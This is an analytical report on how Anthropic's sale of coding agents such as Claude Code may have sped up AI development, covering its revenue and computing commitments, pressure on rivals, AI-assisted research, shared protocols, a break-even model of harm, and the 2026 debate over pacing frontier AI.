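Anthropic had revenue of $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when it released Claude Code, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about 45 times as much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports the company's own latest figure, which projects recent sales over a full year.

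Much of this money goes to computing power. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. Some of that computing power runs Claude for customers, so only part of it speeds up research.

Until recently, investors paid for most of Anthropic's computing. In early 2025 the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of sales. By the third quarter of 2026 it was making $1.70 in sales for every dollar it spent on computing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). Sales now cover all of its computing, including what it uses for research.

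It is harder to say how much of this revenue depends on selling an agent. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, a weak source from an investment site, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total revenue that quarter was $4.7 billion, or $18.8 billion at an annual rate, so Claude Code would have brought in roughly 13%. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models by usage. Many of these businesses presumably run their own agents on Claude, and Anthropic could have sold them model access without offering Claude Code.

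Extra revenue also speeds up AI development less when money is plentiful and chips are scarce. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it was struggling to get enough computing power and had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month to rent Nvidia chips. If Anthropic had not rented those chips, another AI developer might have. In the long run, though, high demand encourages manufacturers to make more chips.

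Anthropic has also made slowing down expensive for itself. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Other tallies are lower because they leave out contracts that Anthropic could cancel or has only planned. But Anthropic must pay for many of these commitments whether or not it uses the capacity, and Understanding AI estimates that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost.

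### Pressure on rivals

Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, then began pushing their staff to use in-house alternatives. Daily use of OpenAI's Codex rose tenfold between early August 2026 and Anthropic's filing in late October. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI saw from Claude Code's success how much demand there was for coding agents.

Competitors also put pressure on Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. Lower prices speed up adoption. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so a company that delays a new model soon loses sales. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative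 to competitors".

These figures don't show how much Anthropic's agents added to a race that was already under way. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS, and both were competing with Google. OpenAI would probably have invested heavily in coding agents even if Anthropic had sold only a chatbot. Anthropic's influence on its rivals has probably grown since then, because the company earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025.

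### Faster work by AI developers

Agents that write software can help develop better AI. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Over the preceding three months, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said that using Claude to help build the next Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

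Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and the figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Despite these figures, Anthropic reported in a system card that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Both can be true, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, and planning and waiting for experiments take the rest. If an agent reduced the coding time to zero, the project would still take 60% as long, so the team would work about 1.7 times as fast. The extra code may also be longer or less useful than what engineers wrote in 2024.

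A speedup of less than double can still matter a great deal. If researchers work 1.5 times as fast, they finish a year's work in eight months. The system card's finding also doesn't cover later models.

Anthropic could have had most of this benefit without selling Claude Code, because its staff could have kept using it privately. By selling it, Anthropic gave the same help to other AI developers, including Meta and Microsoft. A company worried about an AI race has more reason to avoid selling coding agents to rival developers than to avoid selling an agent that files expenses.

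Outside AI companies, the evidence is mainly about how much people use coding agents. Anthropic reported in June that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where developers keep code, had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week using the tool. Most software has nothing to do with developing AI, so these figures are better evidence of faster adoption than of faster progress in AI.

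### Cheaper integration through shared protocols

NIST observed in February 2026 that agents' practical usefulness depends on whether they can work with outside systems and a company's internal data. Connecting them takes much less work with a shared protocol. If 30 agents each need to work with 100 tools, developers would have to write 3,000 connectors to cover every pair separately. With a shared protocol, they need only 130 pieces of software, one for each agent and one for each tool.

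MCP's rapid adoption suggests that developers found it useful, but doesn't show how many months it saved them. Many companies already had their own connectors, and an agent with good connectors could have reached the most popular tools without MCP.

A company could cause the same acceleration by giving away protocols without selling an agent. Claude Code probably gave toolmakers another reason to support MCP, but rivals' agents did too.

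### How much later would other agents have come?

Anthropic is responsible only for acceleration that would not have happened without it. Several companies released agents at around the same time as Claude Code:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cognition, a start-up, announces Devin, an agent for software engineering |
| October 2024 | Anthropic releases a test version of computer use for Claude |
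| January 2025 | Block makes its agent goose open source; OpenAI releases Operator, a browsing agent |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases Codex CLI |
| June 2025 | Google releases Gemini CLI |

Staufer and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. Of the 30 agents in their index, 24 first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. So many companies releasing or upgrading agents at about the same time probably had a common cause, and the most obvious one is that models had become good enough to use tools reliably.

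If OpenAI was already developing Codex CLI when Claude Code appeared, Claude Code made this kind of agent available about two months sooner. If OpenAI started only in response to Claude Code, the speedup could be much larger. But two months is little time to build a product from nothing, and goose was already available, so a speedup of a few months seems more likely than one of several years.

Mass adoption might have taken longer. Codex had been on sale for more than a year before its recent surge in use, so the existence of a similar product does not mean that people would have adopted it as quickly. But without Claude Code, many of its customers might have chosen Codex earlier. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much later such agents would have become available, but they could have taken a full year longer to become popular.

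Neither figure applies to AI development as a whole. Even if Claude Code brought coding agents forward by three months, it may not have brought every later model forward as much. The effect on later models depends on how much the revenue, the competition and the agents themselves sped up research.

### How guidance and standards accelerate AI

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* teaches companies how to build agents, so if the advice works, they will build them faster. A developer who copies one of its patterns might avoid weeks of trial and error. The article brings in no direct revenue and gives rivals little reason to hurry, so it probably speeds up AI development much less than a popular product would. But Anthropic cannot limit who uses the advice, and it helps careless developers as much as careful ones.

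Advice that is only about safety can also speed up adoption. Respondents told NIST that security worries were holding companies back from using agents. If better safeguards remove those worries, more companies will buy agents. If a guideline makes each task 5% less harmful, but companies respond by giving agents 5% more tasks, the total harm hardly changes.

NIST wants this growth. When it launched its standards initiative, NIST said it would ensure that agents are "widely adopted with confidence" and warned that adoption could be "stunted" if agents were unreliable or could not work together. It also planned listening sessions on what was preventing particular industries from adopting AI. Another aim was to cement American dominance at the frontier of the technology, which someone worried about a race would see as a drawback.

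Law could speed up AI development or slow it down. A clear rule may reassure a cautious hospital or bank enough to buy its first agent, while a ban or a slow approval process would delay everyone. Law is the only one of these routes that could slow all the sellers in a country at once.

### A break-even model

The following model is this reference's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose agents cause harm at a constant rate for T months, until better safeguards arrive on a fixed date. If a safety-focused company sells agents, they arrive m months sooner, so the harm lasts for T + m months. But the company's safeguards also reduce the rate of harm by a share r. Selling breaks even when

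(1 − r) × (T + m) = T, which means that r = m / (T + m).

If better safeguards are 36 months away and selling makes agents arrive three months sooner, r is 3/39, or about 8%. Selling does more good than harm if it reduces the rate of harm by more than that.

Suppose the company instead publishes its advice, and this reduces the rate of harm by 5% without speeding up AI development. Total harm is then equivalent to 34.2 months at the original rate. A seller starts from 39 months of harm, so it has to reduce the rate by about 12% to do better. If it also publishes its advice, the benefit of that advice counts towards the 12%.

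| Months by which selling brings agents forward | Reduction needed to break even | Reduction needed to match publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 12% |
| 12 | 25% | 29% |

These reductions apply to the harm from all companies' agents. If a company has 40% of the market and its agent is 20% safer than the ones its customers would otherwise have used, total harm falls by 8% even if no rival copies anything. A company with 5% of the market would have to rely almost entirely on rivals copying it.

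The result changes if agents become more dangerous as they become more capable. Suppose the rate of harm doubles every year. If selling only gets people to use agents three months sooner, the extra months come at the beginning, when agents are weakest, and the break-even reduction falls to about 2%. If selling also brings every later improvement forward by three months, people will be using much more capable agents by the time the safeguards arrive, and the break-even reduction is about 18%. Selling's effect on the speed of AI research therefore matters more than its effect on the speed of adoption.

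Selling may also make the safeguards arrive sooner, because a company learns from its customers. If they arrive three months sooner too, the harm lasts no longer than it would without selling, and any reduction in its rate reduces the total. If they arrive six months sooner, selling reduces total harm by about 8% even if the agents are no safer in the meantime. The evidence on permission prompts suggests a smaller gain, because outside researchers were only a month or two behind Anthropic.

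A safeguard that a company develops through deployment can increase use. Auto mode may have done so, since Anthropic reports extra pull requests among people who use it. If a safeguard made each task 20% less harmful and users did 25% more tasks, total harm would stay the same.

The model works best for frequent, limited harms such as deleted files and mistaken payments. It is poorly suited to a single irreversible catastrophe, because that risk depends on whether people learn to control advanced AI before somebody builds it. Speeding up development by a few months could matter more than all the accidents prevented, or it could make no difference.

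### The 2026 calls to pace development

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

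Six weeks later, Anthropic filed its papers for investors. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, and its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Business Standard reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that using AI this way could pose a considerable safety risk, particularly if it speeds up progress. Anthropic told investors that its scaling policy and work on safety techniques would help it manage the risk.

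Some people in AI safety no longer accept this position. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. More than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. One of them was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company by citing its "race to the top".

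Anthropic's chief executive wants the industry to slow down, so the company can't easily argue that acceleration is harmless. To defend selling agents, it has to argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, or that its rivals would have moved just as fast without it. The second argument is reasonable for the launch of Claude Code, which had close competitors within months. It is weaker today, because Anthropic, with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, now has far more effect on how fast its rivals move.

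An agreement to slow down would strengthen the case for selling agents. If developers limited how quickly they built more capable models, revenue from agents could not speed up that work much. Selling would mainly speed up adoption, and in the model above, the reduction in harm needed for selling to be worthwhile would be closer to 2% than to 18%. Without an agreement, the revenue and competition from selling agents speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow.

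Anthropic has shown that it can hold back on its own to some extent. It delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. But a lasting slowdown would be much harder to afford than one delay, especially for a company that has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars in computing power.
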